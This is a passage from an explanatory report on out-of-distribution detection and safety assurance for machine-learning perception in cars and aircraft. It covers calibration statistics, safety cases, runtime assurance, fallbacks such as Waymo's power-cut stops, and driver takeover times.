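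*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that the guarantee holds only on average over all possible calibration sets, whereas a developer has only one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) showed how false alarm rates vary between calibration sets, using 53 sets of 10,000 house-number images each. They flagged images with p ≤ 0.1 and estimated each set's false alarm rate on more than 520,000 other images. The rates scattered around 10%, as theory predicts. For calibration sets of n images, the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the p-value threshold, rounded down.

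For 10,000 images, the true rate has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. For 1,000 images and a threshold of 0.05, the same formula gives a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

Someone certifying a detector will want to know that its false-alarm rate is low enough with the calibration set actually used. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the beta distribution to search for a stricter threshold that keeps this rate below the target with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration images, flagging an image only when its p-value is at most about 0.041 keeps the true rate at or below 5% with 90% confidence. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so developers can compare thresholds on the calibration set and still rely on the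 bound. Novello and colleagues use these corrections to compute deliberately pessimistic versions of AUROC and FPR95, which they consider more suitable for certification.

None of this limits the miss rate. A detector that ignores the image and uses a random number as its score still has valid conformal p-values. It flags 5% of familiar images, as intended, but misses 95% of unfamiliar ones.

The same ranking argument can bound the miss rate, but only if developers calibrate on dangerous failures instead of familiar images. If they collect 3,000 independent failures and set the threshold at the lowest score among them, they can be 95% confident that the detector will miss at most 1 in 1,000 further failures of the same kind. The bound does not cover other kinds of failure, and the threshold may cause too many false alarms for the detector to be usable.

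### The risk-coverage curve

A safety engineer often wants to know how many errors remain after the detector has rejected the inputs it flags. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses the risk-coverage curve to connect detectors with safety requirements. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 images, of which the model gets 500 wrong.

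| Images rejected | Errors caught | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 90% | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | 450 | 70% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 480 | 50% | 0.4% |

If the safety requirement allows a risk of 1%, rejecting 1,000 images is not enough, but rejecting 3,000 is. The engineers can then judge whether a system that rejects 30% of its images is still worth having. A detector that rejected images at random would leave the risk at 5%, however many it rejected. The three runway monitors in the previous section did only slightly better than that.

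Multiplying coverage by risk gives the share of all inputs that the model misreads and the detector accepts. In the third row this is 0.5%, or 50 images in 10,000. If "error" means a dangerous error, this product can replace the first three factors in the harm formula, though it is measured per input instead of per hour and includes errors on familiar inputs. The product is correct only if the test images have the same mix of conditions as real use. If fog makes up 10% of the test set and 1% of driving, developers have to reweight the results before they use the curve.

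The curve also applies only to one combination of model and detector. Henriksson found that OOD detectors performed differently depending on how far the monitored network's training had progressed, so a manufacturer that retrains the network has to draw the curve again.

Coverage is only a rough guide to how often the system will be available. Rejecting 30% of images could mean brief gaps throughout a journey or a car that is unusable all winter. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing the monitor inside the whole system as well. In a simulator, developers can run the same journeys with and without the monitor and measure how many crashes it prevents and how much driving it interrupts. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a comparison in which simulation revealed several safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

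### Building the safety case

A safety case is the argument that these numbers, together with everything else known about the system, show it is acceptably safe for a stated use. For older machines, engineers could often express a hazard as a condition that a sensor could check directly. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a factory robot must not collide with a person, so its monitor compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. But a car with automatic emergency braking has to treat a pedestrian differently from a moving vehicle. Only the neural network, not the laser, can distinguish the two, so the safety requirement has to apply to the network and its monitor.

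*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a widely used method for doing this, developed at the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Developers work through the stages during development and produce part of the argument and its evidence at each one. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always expresses the requirements as performance, which is how often the model is right, and robustness, which is how well that performance holds up when conditions vary.

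*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians. The process yields 34 items of evidence. Diagrams in a standard format, Goal Structuring Notation, link each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. SMIRK includes an OOD detector, designed by Henriksson, that flags images an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The autoencoder is also a trained network, so it needs its own data, tests and justified threshold.

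### From missed stop signs to a fog limit

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a similar process for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. Hawkins is the lead author of AMLAS, and the British standards body BSI published the paper. The paper follows ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles whose status a later section explains.

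The process starts with the number of stop signs a car may acceptably miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs it will pass in that distance gives the chance of missing any one sign. If the limit were one miss and the car passed 500 signs, to use invented figures, it could miss 1 in 500. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so engineers next decide how many frames need to be right, and how far away the car must recognise the sign to stop comfortably. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

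- The network must detect a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These three requirements then become one requirement on mean average precision, a standard object-detection score that combines missed objects, false detections and position errors. The score must be at least 0.90 under every listed level of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. Hawkins notes that developers still have to justify that a combined score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements.

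Whether the 95% figure is good enough depends on how the missed frames are spread across signs. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames at 30 frames a second. If the missed 5% are scattered, the network misses about nine frames per sign and the car will stop. But a network that recognises 19 signs perfectly and always misses the twentieth also detects signs in 95% of frames, and it misses 1 sign in 20, far more than 1 in 500. The 99% figure also allows about 1,000 false detections an hour, which later software must remove.

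People who did not develop the model run the final tests, with extra images of extreme and difficult conditions. The chosen model keeps its score above 0.90 up to a simulated haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that a result like this might lead the engineers to restrict use of the system above a certain level of fog.

A car with such a restriction would have to recognise when the fog exceeds the limit. The example includes a step that can reject images because of poor light, noise or camera damage, and a rejection could trigger a safe state. But Hawkins sets no requirement for how reliably this step must work. Completing the argument would take one, such as a maximum miss rate for haze above 0.5, and tests showing that the step meets it.

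### An aircraft that looks out for others

Cima and colleagues come closer to setting a requirement for the monitor itself. Their example is a camera system that detects other aircraft by day, either to advise a pilot or to guide an autonomous aircraft. They use aviation's standard severity grades to classify what happens if the system stops working.

| Use | Other aircraft on a collision course | Severity with a warning | Severity without a warning |
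|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a pilot | No | Minor | Major |
| Advice to a pilot | Yes | Minor | Hazardous |
| Autonomous flight | No | Minor | Hazardous |
| Autonomous flight | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

For the autonomous aircraft, the warning goes to the aircraft's other systems. In every row, the warning lowers the severity by one or two grades, and this reduction is the value of the monitor. The ratings for the pilot rest on two uncertain assumptions: that a warned crew will be ready to look for traffic, and that having the system does not make the crew less watchful.

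Certification guidance for large aeroplanes typically allows a hazardous failure at most once in 10⁷ flight hours and a catastrophic one at most once in 10⁹. Suppose that once in 10,000 flight hours, the advisory system fails while another aircraft is on a collision course. To meet the limit for hazardous failures, its monitor could miss at most 1 in 1,000 of these failures, as in the car example.

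The same system could not guide an autonomous aircraft, however good the monitor. When a threat is present, even a failure that the monitor reports is hazardous, so such failures may happen at most once in 10⁷ hours. If the system that finds the aircraft achieved that rate, the monitor could miss 1 failure in 100 without exceeding the limit for catastrophic failures, so most of the safety has to come from that system.

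Cima and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a more general argument. They question the proposal to accept an unproven neural network as long as a trusted monitor watches it, because recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. If the monitor becomes complex enough to recognise danger, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the main function. Even a perfect monitor can only report that the network has failed, and it cannot locate the other aircraft. They would hold the network, the tracking software and the OOD detector together to a high standard of assurance.

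The report on the aircraft system proposes checks on flight conditions such as altitude and time of day, measures of image quality, and a more complex model of what normal images look like. It calls for a careful analysis of how likely unfamiliar data are to get past all three. The public version omits the fault tree, the diagram that would combine the failure rates, so it gives no numerical limit for the monitor.

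### Gaps between the argument and the road

Hodge and colleagues want detector requirements to be measurable from the start, for example a false alarm rate of X% while flagging Y% of unfamiliar inputs, rather than just "a robust OOD detector". But a detector can meet a precise requirement and still leave the system unsafe if the requirement is wrong. Hodge and colleagues describe a semantic gap between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. If a specification lists rain, fog and glare but omits dust, the detector may pass every test and the safety argument will still not cover dust.

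A detector may also be unable to tell apart objects that share features, even if the specification clearly distinguishes them. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of monitor. The combined miss rate will equal the product of the individual miss rates only if the monitors fail independently, and developers have to test whether they do.

Most research on OOD detection also covers only the perception component. Hodge and colleagues note that standard patterns for safety cases barely cover how confidence in one trained component affects confidence in the whole vehicle. The last factor in the harm formula represents that connection as the chance that an undetected error causes harm. This chance depends on speed, traffic, other sensors and the driver, and cannot be estimated from labelled images alone.

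Finally, a safety case can become false after approval. Hodge and colleagues want systems to keep checking its assumptions in use and to log any violations. If the cars in the first example met 0.02 unfamiliar inputs per hour instead of 0.01, they would cause twice the permitted harm even if the detector worked exactly as tested. Operators could not see this directly by counting flags, because only 1 flag in 54 is correct. Somebody would have to review the flagged images to find out how many were really unfamiliar.

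## What should the system do when an input is flagged?

A flag prevents harm only if the system's fallback, meaning what it does instead of using the flagged output, is safer. The harm calculation in the previous section assumed that every flag brings the car to safety. Suppose that the detector just meets its limit of missing 1 dangerous failure in 1,000, but the fallback fails 1 time in 100. Then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1%, of dangerous failures still get through, which is eleven times the limit. Yet most of the studies that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed do not investigate what should follow a flag.

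### The possible responses

| Response | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Discard the frame | The problem is brief, and earlier frames still give a usable estimate |
| Repair the image or give a vaguer answer | The image still contains the information the system needs |
| Rely on another sensor | That sensor works in the same conditions and measures what is missing |
| Slow down | The system has a sound estimate of how far ahead it can detect objects |
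| Stop | Standing still is safe in that place |
| Hand over to a person on board | Somebody is able to take over and has time to do so |
| Ask remote staff | The link works, somebody is free, and the vehicle can wait safely |

At 30 frames a second, discarding ten frames leaves a gap of a third of a second. Tracking software can extend the paths of known objects across that gap, but it cannot predict an object that first appears during it. Discarding frames also fails when the problem persists. In the heaviest fog, Dario and colleagues' runway monitor flagged nearly every image, so discarding the flagged images would have left the tracking software with almost no input.

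Some problems have a specific remedy. Ferreira and colleagues describe software that removes haze or water drops from an image, or fills in pixels damaged by a faulty sensor. A classifier that cannot distinguish between "car" and "truck" can fall back on "vehicle", which may be enough for the driving software. But if the model has no label for the object, no repair will produce the right one, so Ferreira and colleagues advise against any response that relies on getting a better answer from the model.

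The system can slow the car without identifying anything. Suppose its detection range in fog is 60 metres, the hypothetical figure from the Tesla discussion. A car at 65 miles per hour that reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 99 metres to stop, but at 48 miles per hour it needs 60. On a wet road where it can brake only half as hard, it would have to slow to about 36 miles per hour to stop within that range. Slowing down works only if the estimate of the detection range is right, and a car that slows sharply can surprise the traffic behind it.

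### Runtime assurance

Aviation has a standard pattern for fallbacks. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269-17, a practice for drones whose software is too complex to verify by conventional means. It surrounds the complex software with simpler components that engineers can verify. Cima and colleagues illustrate it with the automated taxiing system mentioned earlier, which works as follows:

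1. The complex function, a neural network, finds the runway centreline in camera images to guide the steering.
2. The safety monitor checks the aircraft's position and compares the network's centreline with a conventionally computed one.
3. If a check fails, a switch takes control away from the complex function.
4. The recovery function brakes the aircraft to a standstill.

The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to finish. Suppose an aircraft is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second, switching to the recovery takes one second, and braking takes another five. If the drift falls steadily to zero during braking, the aircraft moves 1 metre sideways before the brakes come on and 2.5 metres afterwards. The monitor must therefore trip while the wheels are still at least 3.5 metres from the edge. A slower recovery would need a wider margin, which would cause more unnecessary stops.

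The system's OOD detector, an autoencoder, can also trigger a stop. The designers did not trust it to enforce safety, so the safety argument has to hold even if the detector misses every unfamiliar image. This is a sensible way to use a detector with an unproven miss rate.

### Can a monitor make an unproven network safe?

EASA does not recognise the ASTM document as an acceptable means of compliance with its rules, and Cima and colleagues doubt that this pattern can work in general. Their first objection is that a safe recovery may not exist. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and although braking on the ground is simple to build, a runway or a motorway may be a bad place to stand still. Airlines and air traffic controllers are also unlikely to tolerate frequent stops. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation of the taxiing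 demonstration, lists staying on the runway or taxiway and minimising unnecessary stops on the runway as the aircraft's two safety aims. These aims conflict whenever the monitor's output is uncertain.

The second objection, from the discussion of safety cases, is that recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. A position check can detect that an aircraft is leaving the runway, but the monitor needs its own perception to detect that another aircraft has strayed onto it. Collins Aerospace likewise questioned whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

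Third, even with a perfect monitor, the network fails as often as before. The switch can also introduce behaviour that is hard to analyse. Cima and colleagues cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of architecture, triggered by maintenance and safety testing.

The best reply to the second objection is that a monitor can be useful without recognising every danger. In an example from the ASTM document, the complex function is a human pilot, and the monitor and recovery system prevent the aircraft from flying into the ground. Checking height against terrain is far easier than flying, and it is useful even though it does nothing about other aircraft. The taxiing monitor is similar. Cima and colleagues accept that the architecture can be a valid solution where it is possible.

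The third objection is true, but it concerns availability more than safety. A landing aid that withdraws its output on half of all approaches is a poor product, but it may be safe if the pilot can land without it. Cima and colleagues' own hazard ratings were one or two grades lower with a warning than without one. They also treat OOD detection as an essential runtime monitor in their design, because they can guarantee a network's performance only on inputs from the distribution it was developed for. They mainly disagree with the ASTM approach about whether a monitor justifies a lower standard of assurance for the network. They seem right about that, at least for tasks where the only recovery is itself hazardous.

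### Two cars standing in live lanes

Many systems stop the car when their confidence is low, because stopping requires little of the perception software. Two fatal crashes show that a stationary car can be dangerous, although the reasons the cars had stopped are not public.

At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of an interstate highway in Florida when an articulated lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver died, and the highway patrol could not explain why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to one of Tesla's reports to NHTSA, which gives the car's speed as 0 and its driver assistance status as "Verified Engaged". Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, in clear weather in Mesa, Arizona, a pickup truck ran into the back of another stationary Model 3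 and killed the Tesla's driver. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, found the same speed and status entries for that crash.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla blacked out the narrative, the software version and the field on whether the road was within the system's operating area in both crash reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars were using FSD or the older Autopilot. Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, or that its driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place. NHTSA's order covers any system engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so the reports do not prove that the software made either car stop. The crashes are evidence that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, but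 they may have nothing to do with how Tesla's software responds to uncertainty.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, provides better evidence on stopping when unsure. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the developers had planned for this situation. A car may still ask remote staff to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer.

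During one traffic signal outage, many Waymo cars sent requests at once. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that "a concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), some signals were out by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

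Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve manually, which fits the remaining 4%. SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figures show that these were stops, and that some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

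The consequences went beyond traffic jams. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the fire that had caused the power cut. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

Waits can grow long when requests arrive only slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 70 staff each answer one request a minute, and requests normally arrive at 60 a minute. If a power cut raises that to 80, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach the front. Testing one car at one traffic signal without power would not reveal this. The safety analysis has to allow for the same event triggering flags across the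 whole fleet, as well as for correlated errors in successive frames.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, puts more of the blame on the fallback. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, and that a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably no longer be classified as able to manage without a human fallback. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first instead of answering requests in order.

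Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This will shorten the queue, but remote staff will check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether that is safe depends on how often the staff used to answer "no", and Waymo does not give that number in its account of the power cut.

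Two events in November 2026 show that Waymo's cars can err both by stopping and by failing to stop. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. A week earlier, California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. In one case, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A rule that made the cars stop more readily might have kept them out of the construction zones, but would probably have left more of them stuck in the city.

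### What remote staff can do

Waymo's remote staff answer specific questions, and the car's software can reject their advice. They do not watch the cars continuously or steer them. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle remotely.

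The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for remote staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. With the longer delay, a question and its answer spend half a second in transit. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 15 metres in that time, and the person answering also needs time to understand the scene. Remote help therefore suits a car that has already stopped or slowed down, and does not protect against an imminent collision.

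Remote help also depends on a working connection. The San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo attributes its delays to the number of requests. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that their cars are often designed to pull over or enter another minimal risk condition if they cannot contact remote staff in time. This plan is reasonable as long as the car can get to the roadside without remote help.

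Remote staff can also be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but none would disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how rare such errors are.

### When the machine can act alone

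A machine can act alone if it can reach a safe state without the flagged output and stay there without creating a new hazard. A car that skips one bad frame meets this condition, as does an aircraft that brakes on an empty taxiway. People don't need an alert for every such event, and they couldn't use 5,400 alerts an hour. The system can log these events instead. Ferreira and colleagues recommend storing flagged images so that developers can label them and retrain the model.

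The system must alert someone when its fallback leaves a problem it cannot solve. If an aircraft stops on an active runway, air traffic controllers need to know so they can keep other aircraft away from it. If a car is going to stop in a live lane, it should warn anyone on board who can drive before it stops, while they can still move it to the roadside.

A person who relies on the output also needs to know when it is missing. If a system rejects a chest X-ray and reports no findings, a clinician may read that as a normal result. Withholding the output is safe only if the system makes clear that it has not assessed the image. Similarly, a pilot needs to be told when the display has stopped showing other aircraft because the detector has failed.

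A system that warns a person still needs an automatic fallback. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car has to drive safely for those ten seconds using perception it has just flagged as unreliable. It also needs a plan in case the driver never responds.

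## What can drivers and pilots do with a warning?

A warning helps only if the person who receives it still has time to act. The time between the first sign of trouble and the hazard has to cover detection, the alert, the person's response, and the braking or steering that follows.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) when a stationary lorry first becomes visible 120 metres ahead. The car will reach it in 4 seconds. Drivers in the simulator experiment of *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* also had 4 seconds. They were travelling at 25 metres per second and were 100 metres from a stopped truck when they heard the request to take over.

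If the system needs 0.3 seconds to detect the lorry and sound an alert, and the driver brakes 2.7 seconds later, the car travels 90 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it would need another 75 metres to stop, but only 30 metres remain, so it hits the lorry at about 52 miles per hour. To stop in time, the driver would have to brake within 1.5 seconds of the lorry coming into view. Swerving needs less room, but the driver first has to check that the next lane is free.

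Slowing down earlier would help far more than a faster detector, since even an instant flag would save only 9 metres. At half the speed, the same 120 metres would leave about 6.7 seconds for detection, alert and response before the driver had to brake.

If fog hides the lorry, the system can also warn earlier by reacting to the fog itself. The test-track study *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* supports this approach. Drivers got the request before the car ahead changed lane and revealed an obstacle. They took about as long to respond whether the request came early or late, so an earlier request left them more time to avoid the obstacle.

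Pilots often have more time than drivers to respond to a warning, and sometimes a better option. An airliner 60 metres above the runway, descending at 3.7 metres per second, is about 16 seconds from touchdown. If a landing aid withdraws its output at that point, the pilot can usually climb away and try again without first working out what went wrong, whereas a driver in a motorway lane has no equivalent manoeuvre.

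### How long people take

Takeover time usually means the time from a takeover request, or from when a hazard appears if there is no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average takeover times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

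Much of that range reflects how much time drivers believed they had. The longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, which left them little reason to hurry. Across the studies, takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. A long takeover time therefore does not always mean that the driver could not have reacted sooner.

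The table shows how much average takeover time changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without another task* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic, compared with none* | +0.49 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
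| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| Request, compared with no request | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only* | −1.41 seconds |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone or tablet has a much larger effect on takeover time than looking at a fixed screen, probably because the driver has to put the device down. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 40 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds. The effect of traffic is less certain. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times.

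Average response times also hide the drivers most likely to crash. In a presentation of the results, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) noted that individual times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. About one driver in seven would then not have touched the controls after 4 seconds, and about one in a hundred would still not have after 7.

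*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. Some studies found this too short for drivers to understand the situation, and recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In studies that reported both a response time and a recommended budget, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond, and the budget left another 6 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 260 metres in that total time, more than twice the distance in the lorry example.

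Drivers need the extra time because touching the brake is only the start of their response. But Liang and colleagues warn that a driver who gets a takeover request long before anything looks wrong may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it. They recommend adjusting the time budget to the driver and the situation. This is sensible in principle, but the car would have to predict how long a particular driver will take, and if its prediction were too short, the slow drivers whom the adjustment is meant to protect would not have enough time.

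### Drivers who should already be watching

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation by level. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's FSD, the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above.

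The gap between Level 2 and Level 3 is smaller than you might expect from the driver's different roles. A Level 3 system needs a takeover request because the driver may not have looked at the road for minutes, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to notice trouble without an alert, and often has to.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases. Many takeovers therefore begin with the driver's own action, but this does not show that drivers foresaw the problem, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and braking itself commonly switches the assistance off.

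Danger often continued to grow after that action. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still approaching the one in front when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterward than in the five seconds before. Conflicts took a median of about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter had not resolved after five.

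They also examined 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on another vehicle. In 97 of these, the car's recorded signals omitted the vehicle visible in the video, registered it late or did not match it. The recordings do not show which component was responsible, but the 97 cases may well include silent failures that an attentive driver caught. Because the data contain only takeovers, they do not show how often drivers missed such failures.

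People tend to pay less attention when a system works well. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers who trusted the automation more looked at a tablet sooner during automated driving. The instruction to keep watching is therefore hardest to follow when a system rarely fails, and that is also when drivers least expect a failure.

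### Showing uncertainty in advance

A car can show the driver how uncertain its automation is before an emergency occurs. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested this in a simulator with drivers who were busy with other tasks. The display showed a face with an uncertain expression when the situation was unclear. Drivers who saw it had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, understood the situation better, and trusted the automation more.

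Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, used seven bars in the instrument cluster to show how well the automation could handle the driving conditions. Drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who didn't, but they took over sooner when they had to and trusted the automation less.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues ran a more detailed test in *Automation Transparency*, with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. A control group had no uncertainty display. The other participants saw an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in thick fog. The display also flashed red for half a second when the rate went up.

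At the end, the car approached a stopped vehicle in fog, and both groups got a takeover request 7 seconds before a collision. Drivers with the heartbeat display took over after 2.1 seconds and the control group after 2.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the drivers with the display kept a larger safety margin. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 for the control group, and they swerved less sharply.

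Eye tracking suggests why. As the fog thickened, drivers with the display spent about 22 percentage points less of their time looking at the tablet, and most of that attention went to the road. The control group drove through the same fog without changing its behaviour. Drivers with the display were therefore more likely to know what was around them when the request came. This is the best argument for showing a flag before any action is necessary.

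The display also had drawbacks. Drivers spent about 12% of their viewing time on it before the request, and they reported more effort. They solved fewer tablet tasks than the control group even in clear conditions, because they kept checking whether the heartbeat had changed. In daily use, people may stop checking a display that nearly always shows the same thing.

The heartbeat followed the simulated visibility exactly, so the experiment in effect tested a perfect fog monitor. A real detector would sometimes speed up the heartbeat in clear air or fail to speed it up in fog, and these errors might reduce or eliminate the benefit.

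### Is more trust better?

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) points out that showing uncertainty raised trust in Beller's experiment and lowered it in Helldin's. Perhaps this is because Helldin's abstract bars didn't show the reason for the uncertainty, while Beller's face was easy to interpret. But this is a guess, since the two experiments differed in many other ways.

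Trust should rise and fall with how well the system is working, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. In the fog experiment, drivers with the heartbeat lowered their trust ratings as visibility got worse, while the control group's ratings did not change. Averaging the ratings over the whole drive would have hidden this pattern.

A newer experiment, *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), shows how misleading trust can be. Each of its 48 drivers experienced six silent failures, in which the car made no takeover request. A display projected onto the view of the road showed one group coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a second group the car's planned path, and a third group both. A fourth group saw neither. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

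The boxes alone raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by about 0.6 points on a scale that went up to 7. The planned path raised trust instead. Compared with drivers who had no display, those who saw only the path rated their trust 15.5 points higher, and those who saw both displays rated it 20.8 points higher, on a scale where the average was 46. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard, and a display that raises trust at that point is a bad safety feature, even if people like it.

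Drivers took over in time in about 85% of events, and neither display had a significant direct effect on whether they did. Drivers with better awareness succeeded more often, so the boxes may have helped indirectly. But with only 12 drivers per display, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Darkness clearly mattered more than the displays, as drivers succeeded less often at night.

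In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched videos of car journeys over three days. Coloured overlays showed what software had detected and what it predicted pedestrians would do. Participants' trust and perceived safety rose over time, but they disliked inconsistent overlays. They never had to take over the driving, so we do not know whether their growing trust would have made them safer or merely slower to intervene.

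### The cockpit

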